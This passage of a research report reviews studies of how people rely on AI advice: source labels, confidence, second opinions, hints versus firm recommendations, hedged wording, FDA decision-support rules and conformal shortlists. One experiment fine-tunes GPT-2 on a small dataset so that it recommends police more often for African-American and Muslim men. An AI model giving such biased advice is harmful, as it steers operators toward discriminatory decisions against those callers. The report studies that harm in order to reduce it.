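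Vodrahalli and colleagues also estimated how several factors affect the odds of responding. A person who would otherwise respond half the time would respond about 36% of the time if they were one standard deviation more confident in their first answer. An equally large increase in their belief that this kind of adviser is better at the task would instead raise the figure to about 56%, and one in the confidence of the advice would raise it to about 55%. People's confidence in themselves thus had a larger effect than their belief about the adviser. The effect of that belief was also less stable: in the painting task, it fell to about zero when the researchers told participants that the advice was 65% accurate, and became negative when they said it was 95% accurate.

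### ChatGPT, other students and linguists

In Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments, the answers labeled as AI came from people. *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024, revised February 2026) used advice from a real language model. In the study, 87 students at the University of Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles and estimated what percentage of each a person had written. GPT-2, an early language model, had written the rest. After making a first estimate, the students saw one from either GPT-4, a later model then used in ChatGPT, or another student, and could revise their own.

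Accuracy was 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the estimate and the truth. ChatGPT and other students were almost equally accurate, averaging 72.1 and 71.9. But participants relied more on ChatGPT, with an average weight of advice of 0.59, compared with 0.33 for other students. Accuracy rose from 70.3 to 73.4 in the group advised by ChatGPT, and from 71.3 to 72.7 in the group advised by students.

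Good advice was more likely to improve the final estimate when it came from ChatGPT than when it came from another student, but poor advice was less likely to. The extra weight people gave ChatGPT's advice therefore did not reflect a better ability to tell good advice from bad. The results are what one would expect if people moved further towards everything ChatGPT told them, which would increase both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

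In 2025, Fu and Hanaki ran further sessions with 133 students and added linguists as a source of advice. The weight of advice was 0.55 for the linguists, 0.51 for ChatGPT and 0.32 for students from the earlier sessions. The participants gave the linguists' estimates the most weight, although they were the least accurate of the three, with an average of 69.2. Fu and Hanaki caution against comparing the sources' skill, because the linguists, unlike the students, weren't paid for accuracy. The participants had no feedback on individual articles and little besides the label to judge the advice by.

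These results support only part of the two-step account. In Fu and Hanaki's data, the source of the advice and people's prior beliefs affected both whether people responded and how far they moved their estimates. Advice far from their first estimate made people more likely to respond, but those who did moved a smaller share of the distance toward it.

### Physicians and the AI label

*AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) found that the labelled source of a test result strongly affected how 372 primary care physicians in Denmark responded to it. Each physician read about six hypothetical patients who might have a bacterial urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of an infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. One group saw results labelled as coming from a dipstick, a common urine test, and the other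 saw results labelled as coming from an AI tool.

The researchers told both groups of physicians that the result, whether from the AI tool or the dipstick, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it would flag 80% of infections and clear 60% of patients without one. But physicians changed their estimates 41% less for the AI tool than for the dipstick, and about a third of them more or less ignored the tool. Those who ignored it worked in clinics that used less technology, but their prescribing and clinical practice were similar to the others'. Physicians who were sceptical of the tool or concerned about its lack of transparency were also more likely to ignore it.

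Physicians also interpreted AI results differently from dipstick results. With these error rates, a negative result is more informative than a positive one. A positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8/0.4), which raises a 50% chance to 67%. A negative result cuts the odds to a third (0.2/0.6), which lowers a 50% chance to 25%. Physicians allowed for this difference with the dipstick but not with the AI tool. They adjusted about the right amount after a positive AI result but too little after a negative one, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

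Ignoring the tool altogether is response bias. Failing to distinguish its stronger results from its weaker ones looks more like a discrimination problem, because similar physicians made that distinction when they knew the test. We cannot calculate d′ here because the patients were hypothetical and the researchers chose the results at random.

Other experiments with physicians have found that the label has little or no effect. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed it came from. Vodrahalli and colleagues found similar results when they asked 37 dermatologists whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The dermatologists responded to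 29.7% of the advice labeled as AI and 29.8% of the advice labeled as human, and their accuracy rose by just over 6 points with either label.

One explanation for the difference is that the studies compared AI with different alternatives. Huang and colleagues compared an unfamiliar tool with a test that physicians use all the time. The dermatologists compared AI with an unnamed human, and physicians may treat an AI tool much as they would treat a stranger. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that in practice, human advice usually comes from a colleague the dermatologist knows and trusts.

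Studies of attitudes show more resistance to AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed participants identical medical advice under different labels and found that people were less willing to follow it when the label mentioned AI, even AI supervised by a physician. Participants only reported their willingness, which, like trust, may not match what people do. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice from an AI and from experts, and could not tell which was which. They tended to prefer the AI's advice, yet about 94% preferred whichever advice they believed an expert had written. They may have guessed that the advice they liked better came from the expert, so this result doesn't necessarily show prejudice against AI.

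### Confidence and expertise

Unlike a label, the operator's own confidence can improve discrimination, even if the operator has no idea how to judge the advice itself. In the example of 100 cases, suppose the operator feels sure about 50 cases and gets 45 of them right, and feels unsure about the other 50 and gets 25 right. The totals are the same as before, but the conflicts now fall into two very different groups:

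| | Only the model is right | Only the operator is right |
|---|---|---|
| Operator sure | 4 | 9 |
| Operator unsure | 20 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 14 |

An operator who accepts the advice only when unsure gains 20 correct answers and loses 5, ending with 85 correct, compared with the model's 80. The operator accepts 83% of the correct advice and 36% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.3.

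Accepting advice only when unsure works only if the operator is right more often when they feel sure. If they were right 70% of the time whether they felt sure or not, this would be the same as accepting half the advice at random, and they would get 75 right. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that unsure people respond more to advice, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that they responded in the right cases.

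Expertise usually makes people less likely to accept a model's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, with 301 lay people. The professionals relied less on algorithmic advice and were less accurate as a result. Among the dermatologists, those with more years of experience responded to advice less often, but experience had no significant effect on how much they changed their answers. The Epocrates synopsis also describes aversion to algorithmic advice as strongest among people with high expertise.

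Experts who reject more advice aren't necessarily making a mistake. Suppose the operator in the example got 90 cases right alone, with the same model and independent errors. Only the operator would be right in 18 cases and only the model in 8, so accepting all the advice would lower the operator's score from 90 to 80. Experts do make a mistake if they keep rejecting advice from a model that is more accurate than they are and can't tell which advice to accept.

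Expertise might also help people recognise bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. As with a high RSR, we would need to see how physicians respond to right advice to know whether they were better at telling good advice from bad or just tended to reject advice.

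### Pay and stakes

Early experiments found that people used a good model less when mistakes cost them money. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, in *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, cite studies from 1986 and 1990 in which financial incentives seemed to make people put in more unproductive effort of their own instead of relying on the algorithm.

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which almost 1,500 participants estimated prices with advice from an algorithm. Some earned a fixed amount, some earned more for accurate estimates, and some competed for a prize. Both kinds of performance pay led people to rely on the algorithm more than fixed pay did. It is unclear why this differs from the older results, though people may have become more used to algorithms since then.

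Relying on advice more often is a change in response bias. Performance pay would improve discrimination only if it led people to check the advice and reject the bad estimates. Its effects are also a limited guide to how people treat advice when the stakes at work are high. A participant who guesses badly loses a bonus, while a physician who follows bad advice may harm a patient and be held responsible, which could make physicians more or less likely to accept advice.

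### A second opinion

A second opinion can improve discrimination directly, because it gives the operator evidence about whether the first piece of advice is right. Suppose a second model also judges the 100 cases with 80% accuracy, and its errors are independent of both the operator's and the first model's. It agrees with the first model in about 19 of the 24 conflicts where the first model is right, and with the operator in about 11 of the 14 where the operator is right. An operator who goes with the majority gets about 86 cases right, compared with 80 for either model. In conflicts, this operator accepts the first model's advice 80% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong, so d′ is about 1.7.

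People react to disagreement between advisers. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes an experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor, who then consulted an AI system. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when the AI agreed. Disagreement led them to see more medical uncertainty and to think the doctor lazier. The experiment measured impressions, not decisions, but becoming less certain is a reasonable response to an independent adviser who disagrees.

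The benefit disappears if the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, since it then agrees with bad advice as often as with good advice. People seem to underestimate this problem. Huang and colleagues showed some physicians both an AI result and a dipstick result, and explained that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. The physicians adjusted their estimates almost exactly as much as when the two results were independent. They were also more likely to prescribe antibiotics after two positive results than after a positive AI result alone, even though the dipstick added no information. For a patient who starts with a 50% chance of infection, counting the same evidence twice would raise the estimate to 80% instead of 67%.

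## The difference between a hint and a firm recommendation

A firm recommendation names the answer or action the operator should choose, while a hint gives the operator relevant information and leaves the conclusion to them. For example, a model giving a hint could mark a patch of a scan without diagnosing it, or flag a call to a crisis hotline as risky without suggesting who should respond. In most of the experiments described so far, the advice named an answer or gave an estimate.

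The main argument for hints is that an operator who has to draw the conclusion will think about the case, and may then notice that the model is wrong. The main worry is that hints are just less persuasive, so people ignore the good ones along with the bad.

### Content, wording and default

People call advice a hint for at least three reasons. It may give only part of the answer, be worded tentatively, or have no effect unless the operator acts on it. Advice can have any one of these features without the others.

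Content is how much of the answer the advice gives away. Suppose a rash could be any of eight equally likely conditions. Identifying the right one takes three yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the list. Naming the condition answers all three, while a shortlist of two answers two and leaves one to the operator. With only two classes, advice can't shorten the list without giving the answer, because ruling out one class identifies the other: "this video isn't real" gives away as much as "this video is fake". A hint on a two-class task therefore has to be about something other than the class, such as a piece of evidence.

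Wording means how strongly the model states its answer. "This is a melanoma" and "I'm not sure, but this could be a melanoma" give the same diagnosis, but the first is firmer.

The default is what happens if the operator does nothing. One moderation system might take down every video that the model calls fake unless an editor objects within an hour. Another might show the editor the same advice but leave the video up until the editor removes it. If the editor never gets to 20 of these videos, the first system takes down all 20 and the second leaves them up. The editor has in effect accepted or rejected the model's advice, depending on the default, without considering it.

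### A test for telling them apart

In this report, advice is a hint if an operator who believed it completely would still have a judgment to make, and a firm recommendation if believing it would settle the decision. The distinction depends only on the content of the advice, so polite wording doesn't turn a firm recommendation into a hint. Expressions of doubt don't either, because they concern how far to believe the advice, and the definitions assume complete belief.

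Whether advice is a hint or a firm recommendation can depend on what the operator has to decide. If the task is to classify a spot as malignant or benign, "97% malignant" is a firm recommendation, because an operator who believes it has nothing left to decide. But a surgeon deciding whether to operate still has to consider the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes, so for the surgeon it is a strong hint.

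A risk flag on a hotline call is a hint if the operator must still judge whether the risk justifies sending the police. If the hotline's rules required operators to send the police for every flagged call, the flag would settle the decision.

A marked region on a scan can be a hint or a firm recommendation, depending on what the mark means. If it means "look here", the radiologist still has to work out what the spot is. If the software marks only what it classifies as a tumour, a radiologist who believes the mark has accepted the diagnosis. A radiologist who fully trusts the software to mark everything suspicious also has no reason to examine the rest of the scan, so even a "look here" mark may act as a firm recommendation to treat the unmarked areas as clear.

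A leading question asserts nothing, but it can still suggest something to the operator. An operator who accepts the suggestion in "Could this be a melanoma?" has a diagnosis, whereas one who accepts the suggestion in "Is the border irregular?" has only a piece of evidence and still has to decide what it means for this patient.

The test covers which choices the advice leaves open, but people may not use that freedom. A busy operator may contact the police for every flagged call even though no rule requires it. It takes an experiment to find out whether hints protect people from bad advice.

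### Eight calls to a crisis hotline

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared hints with firm recommendations. They recruited 438 clinicians by emailing hospital staff in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they believed the man might turn violent.

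The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it identified him as Muslim or did not mention religion. Different participants therefore saw the same emergency with different identities, so any difference in how often they called the police for each identity could not be due to the emergencies themselves.

In the study, 102 clinicians and 108 non-experts decided without advice. The other participants received advice from one of two versions of GPT-2. One version was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, while the other suggested it equally often for all groups. Extra training on only 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create the biased version.

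The researchers also varied the form of the advice. Some participants saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag that read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". When the model favoured medical help, the recommendation group saw advice to send it and the flag group saw no flag. Each participant received only one form of advice from one version of the model.

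Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police in two kinds of case. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If a participant would call the police for a Caucasian man half the time, a ratio of 1.5 means they would do so 60% of the time for an African-American man in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
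|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for the biased recommendation are statistically significant, and none of the others are. Participants who showed no measurable bias by themselves treated African-American and Muslim men worse when a biased model told them what to do, and clinical experience gave no clear protection. When the biased model only flagged calls, the disparities did not appear. (The unbiased model produced no significant disparities in either form.)

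The participants may still have had biases that the experiment did not bring out. The summaries stated race and religion openly, for instance by mentioning that a man didn't drink because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues note that a name, an accent or a photograph might have produced more biased decisions even without advice.

The contrast between the two forms is also less certain than it looks in the table. A significant result for one form and a non-significant result for the other don't by themselves establish that the forms differ. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals gives a significant difference between the biased recommendation and the biased flag for Muslim men, among both clinicians and non-experts. The difference is in the same direction in all four comparisons, but for African-American men it isn't significant among either clinicians or non-experts.

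### Better judgment or neglect?

Adam and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that flags leave people enough leeway to correct a model's mistakes. But a biased flag would also have no influence on people who ignored flags altogether. Responses to the unbiased model can help distinguish these explanations, because people who use flags with judgment should still follow that model's flags, while people who ignore flags should not.

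The researchers measured how closely participants followed the advice by comparing the odds of calling the police when the model suggested it with the odds when it did not:

| Odds ratio for following the advice | Unbiased model | Biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, recommendation | 2.74 | 2.82 |
| Non-experts, recommendation | 2.87 | 3.82 |
| Clinicians, flag | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts, flag | 1.18 | 0.99 |

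Both groups followed recommendations from either model. At an odds ratio of 2.82, a clinician who would call the police half the time when the model recommended medical help would call them 74% of the time when it recommended calling the police.

Ignoring the flags explains the non-experts' results well enough. They barely followed even the unbiased flag, and their ratio of 1.18 isn't significantly different from 1. Someone who ignores all flags also gains nothing from good ones, so this would be a shift in response bias with no improvement in discrimination. Inattention may have played a part. The researchers removed 2,347 duplicate responses from non-experts, compared with 15 from clinicians, so some online participants may not have been reading carefully. Someone who only skims a call can still obey a recommendation, but has to think about the call to use a flag.

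The clinicians followed the unbiased flag (1.57) but not the biased one (0.87). We would expect this if they weighed each flag against the call and dismissed the ones that made no sense. But the evidence is thin, because the difference between the two figures has a p-value of about 0.05 (calculated from the confidence intervals), right at the usual threshold for significance.

Another explanation from Adam and colleagues is that the biased model suggested calling the police more often overall, and clinicians may have found it unreasonable to call them that often. In that case, the clinicians noticed that the model raised too many alarms and discounted all its flags, much as some participants in von Felten and colleagues' study seem to have given up on the model that kept diagnosing dengue. Discounting a bad adviser is sensible, but people can do it without being able to tell its good advice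 from its bad advice. Clinicians who saw recommendations instead of flags from the same biased model did not discount them, so under either explanation, the flags seem to have made a bad model easier to disregard.

The experiment can't measure anyone's accuracy, because the calls had no agreed right answers. Since identities were assigned at random, a disparity across many calls is good evidence of error, but it doesn't show which decisions were wrong. A suggestion to call the police could be reasonable in a particular case even if it came from the biased model. So there is no way to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, or to know what the non-experts lost by ignoring the unbiased flags.

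### What else the flag changed

The flag and the recommendation differ more in content than in wording, because the recommendation names an action and the flag describes a danger. The recommendation's "our model thinks you should" is, if anything, more tentative than the flag's "our model has flagged". The experiment therefore can't show that soft wording protects people.

The flag is also close to the boundary between a hint and a firm recommendation. Participants were told to call the police only for men who might turn violent, so anyone who fully believed a flag for risk of violence only had to judge whether the risk was high enough. Some organisations remove even that judgment. Adam and colleagues note that in some places officials convert risk scores into recommended actions when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, which turns a hint into a firm recommendation.

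The two forms also differed in what participants saw when the model favoured medical help. The recommendation group saw a recommendation for it, while the flag group saw nothing. The odds ratio for recommendations therefore compares a push towards the police with a push away from them, but the ratio for flags only compares a flag with no message. The recommendations would get a higher ratio even if each message were equally persuasive.

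Suppose a recommendation pushes equally hard in both directions. The effect of a single recommendation on the odds is then the square root of the ratio. For clinicians with the unbiased model, this is √2.74, or about 1.66, which is hardly more than the 1.57 for the flag. With the biased model it is √2.82, or about 1.68, compared with 0.87. On this assumption, clinicians gave a flag from the sound model about as much weight as a recommendation, and gave a flag from the biased model none. That would favour the view that the flag left their judgment intact. Non-experts still come out as neglecting flags, with 1.69 for a recommendation and 1.18 for a flag from the unbiased model. (The correction is too large if participants took a missing flag as a sign that the man was harmless.)

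A cleaner experiment would use cases with known answers and vary content and wording separately. Each group of participants would see one of four messages: "call the police", "you might want to call the police", "this man is dangerous" or "this man may be dangerous". Everyone would see a message for every case, so that missing messages did not bias the comparison towards one form.

### Tentative wording

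People can become less reliant on a language model's answers when it expresses uncertainty in the first person, with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Kim et al. (2024) on this effect.

Relying less on the model helps only if people mainly reject its wrong answers. In the example of 100 cases, the operator and the model disagree on 38, and the model is right on 24 of those. Suppose the operator can't tell good advice from bad, and accepts 60% of it when the model sounds sure but only 30% when it hedges.

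| When the model hedges | Right advice accepted (of 24) | Wrong advice accepted (of 14) | Cases right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 14.4 | 8.4 | 76.0 |
| Always | 7.2 | 4.2 | 73.0 |
| On 4 right and 10 wrong answers | 13.2 | 5.4 | 77.8 |

When the model hedges on everything, the operator gets 3 fewer cases right, because most of the advice they now reject is correct. When it hedges mostly on its wrong answers, the operator gets nearly 2 more right. In that row, the operator's d′ rises from 0 to about 0.4, although they are no better at judging the cases themselves, because they are responding to wording that helps distinguish good advice from bad.

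Tentative wording is useful to the extent that the model hedges where it is likely to be wrong, and harmful if the model hedges on right answers and sounds sure of wrong ones. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically failed to express their uncertainty, which creates a risk that people will over-rely on wrong answers. Developers can't fix this just by telling a model to sound more humble. If the model adds the same hedge to every answer, the hedge doesn't help people tell which answers to doubt, and they may learn to skip over it.

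A model can also seem less forceful by asking questions before it answers, but this may make people check its answers less. Zheng and colleagues gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or arranging a dinner for friends. Half got the assistant's answer straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it. Each person received one answer that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one, such as a deadline for installing the lock. They could catch these mistakes by comparing the answer with the written brief.

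The people who had answered questions were more satisfied with the assistant and felt it understood them better. But they spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about. Their general trust in the assistant was no higher than the other group's. Yet 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI in daily life.

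Because people's replies also shaped the answers they received, some of the extra acceptance may have come from advice that suited them better. The tasks were consumer choices, which have more than one acceptable answer, so the effect may differ for a diagnosis. The assistant asked its questions first and then told people what to choose, so its advice was still a recommendation rather than a hint. Questions about the answer itself may have a different effect. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions that prompted people to reason about a model's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims.

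Friendliness is distinct from tentativeness, and the evidence that it affects reliance is weak. In *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot*, a bachelor's thesis with 108 participants, Oleksa (2026) found no significant difference in weight of advice between a warm chatbot, a neutral one, and one that talked as if it shared the user's problem. But participants did not perceive the chatbots as meaningfully different, so a more noticeable change of tone could still have an effect.

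### Lists and directives in US medical regulation

The difference between directing a decision and informing it can also determine how US regulators treat medical software. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition escapes the requirements that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies to devices, such as review before it goes on sale. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

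1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The third criterion separates lists from directives. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA's guidance on the law, interprets "recommendations" to mean options for the professional to consider. Software that lists treatments for a patient's irregular heartbeat meets the criterion, even if it ranks them, but software that gives "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not. FDA has justified the distinction by citing automation bias, arguing that people are more likely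 to accept a single output without considering other information than to accept one item from a list.

FDA's third criterion depends mostly on whether the professional sees one output or several, which is not quite the distinction between a hint and a firm recommendation. A doctor who fully believes a ranked list of treatments can choose the first one, so the list is a firm recommendation by the test of complete belief, but FDA counts it as a set of options. A risk score is a hint by the same test, because it leaves the doctor to decide what to do, but FDA counts it as a specific output. Adam and colleagues compare their flags to risk scores, so the form of advice that seemed to protect clinicians in their experiment resembles one that fails the criterion. Tentative wording makes little difference, since software that reports that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease also fails.

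FDA treats a model that looks for tumours as a device whether it marks a suspicious region or names a diagnosis, because the first criterion excludes any software that analyses medical images.

#### What changed in 2026

FDA revised the guidance on January 6, 2026 and reissued it on January 29. FDA staff stressed at a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that the four criteria are part of the statute and stayed the same. The main change is that FDA does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices when software fails the third criterion because it gives a single output, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

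One of FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA staff confirmed that the policy can also cover a single risk score. Such software is still legally a device, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that FDA can withdraw its leniency from a product or a whole category if it later decides controls are necessary.

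Another law firm, Covington, notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA did not say how developers should determine when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. In another of FDA's examples, the software may present several possible diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". If the model itself makes that judgment, an overconfident model will leave out alternatives it should have shown, and the doctor will see a firm recommendation in the cases where a list would have been most useful. The software must still let the doctor review the basis for the recommendation, but the doctor may have less reason to do so when it presents no alternative.

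The revision also moved time pressure from the third criterion to the fourth. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack or similar event can benefit from the new policy, but not if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, because FDA considers that the professional wouldn't have time to review the basis for the prediction. A hint is only useful to someone who has time to make the judgment it leaves open.

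FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI classifies advice differently from the January guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), part of the proposed risk scale runs from non-directive information, through information that directs an action, to systems that act under supervision and finally systems that act fully autonomously. MedTech Dive reports that the lowest-risk category covers informational, non-directive output, such as a risk score. This scale groups a risk score with hints, but under the January guidance a risk score fails the criterion that a list of options meets.

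One document is about whether software counts as a device at all, while the other is about how risky a device is. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also has no force at present. In it, FDA says the paper is a basis for discussion and does not propose any change in policy. FDA invited comments until October 19, 2026.

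## Shortlists, stated confidence and general rules

A model can help an operator without making the choice by offering a shortlist, the form of advice that FDA's third criterion favours. It can also state its confidence in an answer as a percentage, which gives the operator a reason to accept or reject the answer, or give a general rule for the operator to apply.

### How a model makes a shortlist

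The simplest shortlist contains the model's most probable answers, such as the top three. It is equally long for every case, so it includes needless alternatives when the model is nearly certain and may omit the right answer when the model is unsure. A statistical method called conformal prediction varies the length instead. The developer chooses an error rate, say 10%, and the method produces lists that omit the right answer no more often than that on average. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe the standard steps:

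1. Set aside some cases with known answers that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. With n cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the threshold.

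With 99 held-out cases and a 10% error rate, the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The list then keeps every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. Three patients with a rash that could be any of eight conditions might get these lists:

| Patient | Model's probabilities | Shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| A | Eczema 93%, psoriasis 4%, six others 3% in total | Eczema |
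| B | Eczema 46%, psoriasis 30%, ringworm 17%, five others 7% in total | Eczema, psoriasis, ringworm |
| C | All eight conditions 12.5% each | Empty |

With this simple score, the list can be empty when the model is least certain, as happens with Patient C. Designers can let the operator choose from all the answers in such cases.

The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100 scores. The right answer makes the list if it ranks 90th or lower, which has a probability of 90%. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model will produce long lists. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, give the general form:

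1 − α ≤ P(right answer is on the list) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

### What the guarantee doesn't promise

The 90% is an average over all the sets of held-out cases the developer could have drawn. Any particular set of 99 will give a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too loose. Under the distribution that Straitouri and colleagues give, the true figure has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it would not be unusual for the lists to contain the right answer only 87% of the time. With 999 held-out cases, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

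The 90% is also an average over new cases. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are easy and 20 are hard. Lists that contain the right answer for 98% of the easy cases and 58% of the hard ones meet the guarantee, since 78.4 + 11.6 = 90, but an operator with a hard case gets a much less reliable list than 90% suggests. Cresswell and colleagues warn that the guarantee may not hold for subgroups such as cases with long lists. Yet in their own experiment, they told participants on screen that there was "a 92% probability the answer is one of" the options listed, as if the average applied to each case.

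The argument about ranks also fails if new cases differ from the held-out ones, as when a hospital tests the model on adults and then uses it on children.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*: the guarantee has no clear connection to what a decision maker is trying to achieve. If a list contains "harmless mole" and "melanoma", a doctor deciding whether to operate needs to know how likely each is. The list omits these probabilities, although the model computed them to make it.

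### Trials of shortlists

Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. A third got no help, a third saw the model's top three answers, and a third saw a conformal list. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal lists were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers.

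In all three tasks, people were more accurate with the conformal lists than with the top three. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with the conformal lists and 55.4% with the top three. The model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, but no group saw only that answer. The trial therefore shows that lists of varying length are better than lists of fixed length, but it did not test either against a firm recommendation.

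The conformal lists helped most when they contained a single answer, which is a firm recommendation. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from firm recommendations rather than hints.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) had 600 people label 16 photos each, choosing from 1,000 labels. Participants saw no advice, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal list. On ordinary photos, people did no better with the conformal lists than with the other forms of advice, and sometimes did worse.

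The conformal lists had some advantage on photos distorted with heavy blur, snow or frost. On the hard distorted photos, the model's top answer was almost never right and its top ten often missed the right label, but 90% of the conformal lists contained it. These lists were very long, averaging 30 labels in one group of photos and 91 in another. They seem to have given people labels to consider when the model's best guess was useless. But distorted photos break the assumption behind the guarantee, and in other samples of them the lists contained the right label only about 80% of the time, against a target of 95%.

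#### Forcing a choice from the list

Participants in both trials could choose an answer that wasn't on the list. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether people should have that choice. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted images into 16 categories. One version of the system made people choose from the list, while the other let them pick any category through an "Other" option. People alone were right 76.0% of the time and the model 84.8%. At every useful error rate, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list.

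Letting people choose an answer outside a shortlist can make them less accurate. Suppose the list contains the right answer in 95 of 100 cases, and a person who must choose from it gets 85 of those right. Someone who may choose other answers could gain at most 5 cases. If they also reject the list in a tenth of the 95 cases where it contains the right answer, they lose about 8 cases they would have got right. The option therefore helps only people who can tell when the list is wrong, which again requires discrimination.

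But an operator who must choose from the list no longer has the final say. If the list has only one entry, the model's output determines the answer. If the operator can see that the right answer is missing, they must still give a wrong one. Straitouri and colleagues, who proposed forced choice on the basis of simulations, accept that experts may need to be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

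The designer also must choose the error rate. A lower rate gives longer lists, which omit the right answer less often but leave more options to choose from. To find the best rate, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez assume that anyone who picks the right answer from a list would also have picked it from a shorter list that still contained it. One response then gives information about many possible lists, so the system can find a good rate with far fewer trials. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because a person can't answer the same case afresh with two different lists. The study did confirm the weaker claim that, on average, people did better with shorter lists that contained the right answer, except on very easy images.

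*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) proposes that the person make a shortlist first. An algorithm then combines this list with the model's output to form a joint list, with safeguards against making the person's list worse.

### Two candidates with reasons

A shortlist can also include an argument for each option. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using a wider range of tasks than the fact-checking that Jain and colleagues studied. They assembled 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual research, long texts and detecting deceptive AI assistants. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and 420 people recruited online provided the unaided answers.

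Xu and colleagues dropped one source of questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the people's majority answer. A rule that assigned each question to the model or the people based on their confidence was right 69.3% of the time. It could not have done much better, because the people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

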